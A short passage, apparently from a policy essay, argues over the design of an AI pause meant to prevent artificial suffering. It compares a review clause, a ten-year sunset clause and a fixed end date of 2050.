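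A review clause therefore seems worth having in an AI pause, provided the ban stays in force during the review. If the only clause available were a ten-year sunset, people who fear artificial suffering would do better with no clause and a ban that ends in 2050. They would lose the chance to correct a bad ban early, but companies could not end the ban in 2037 just by blocking a vote.
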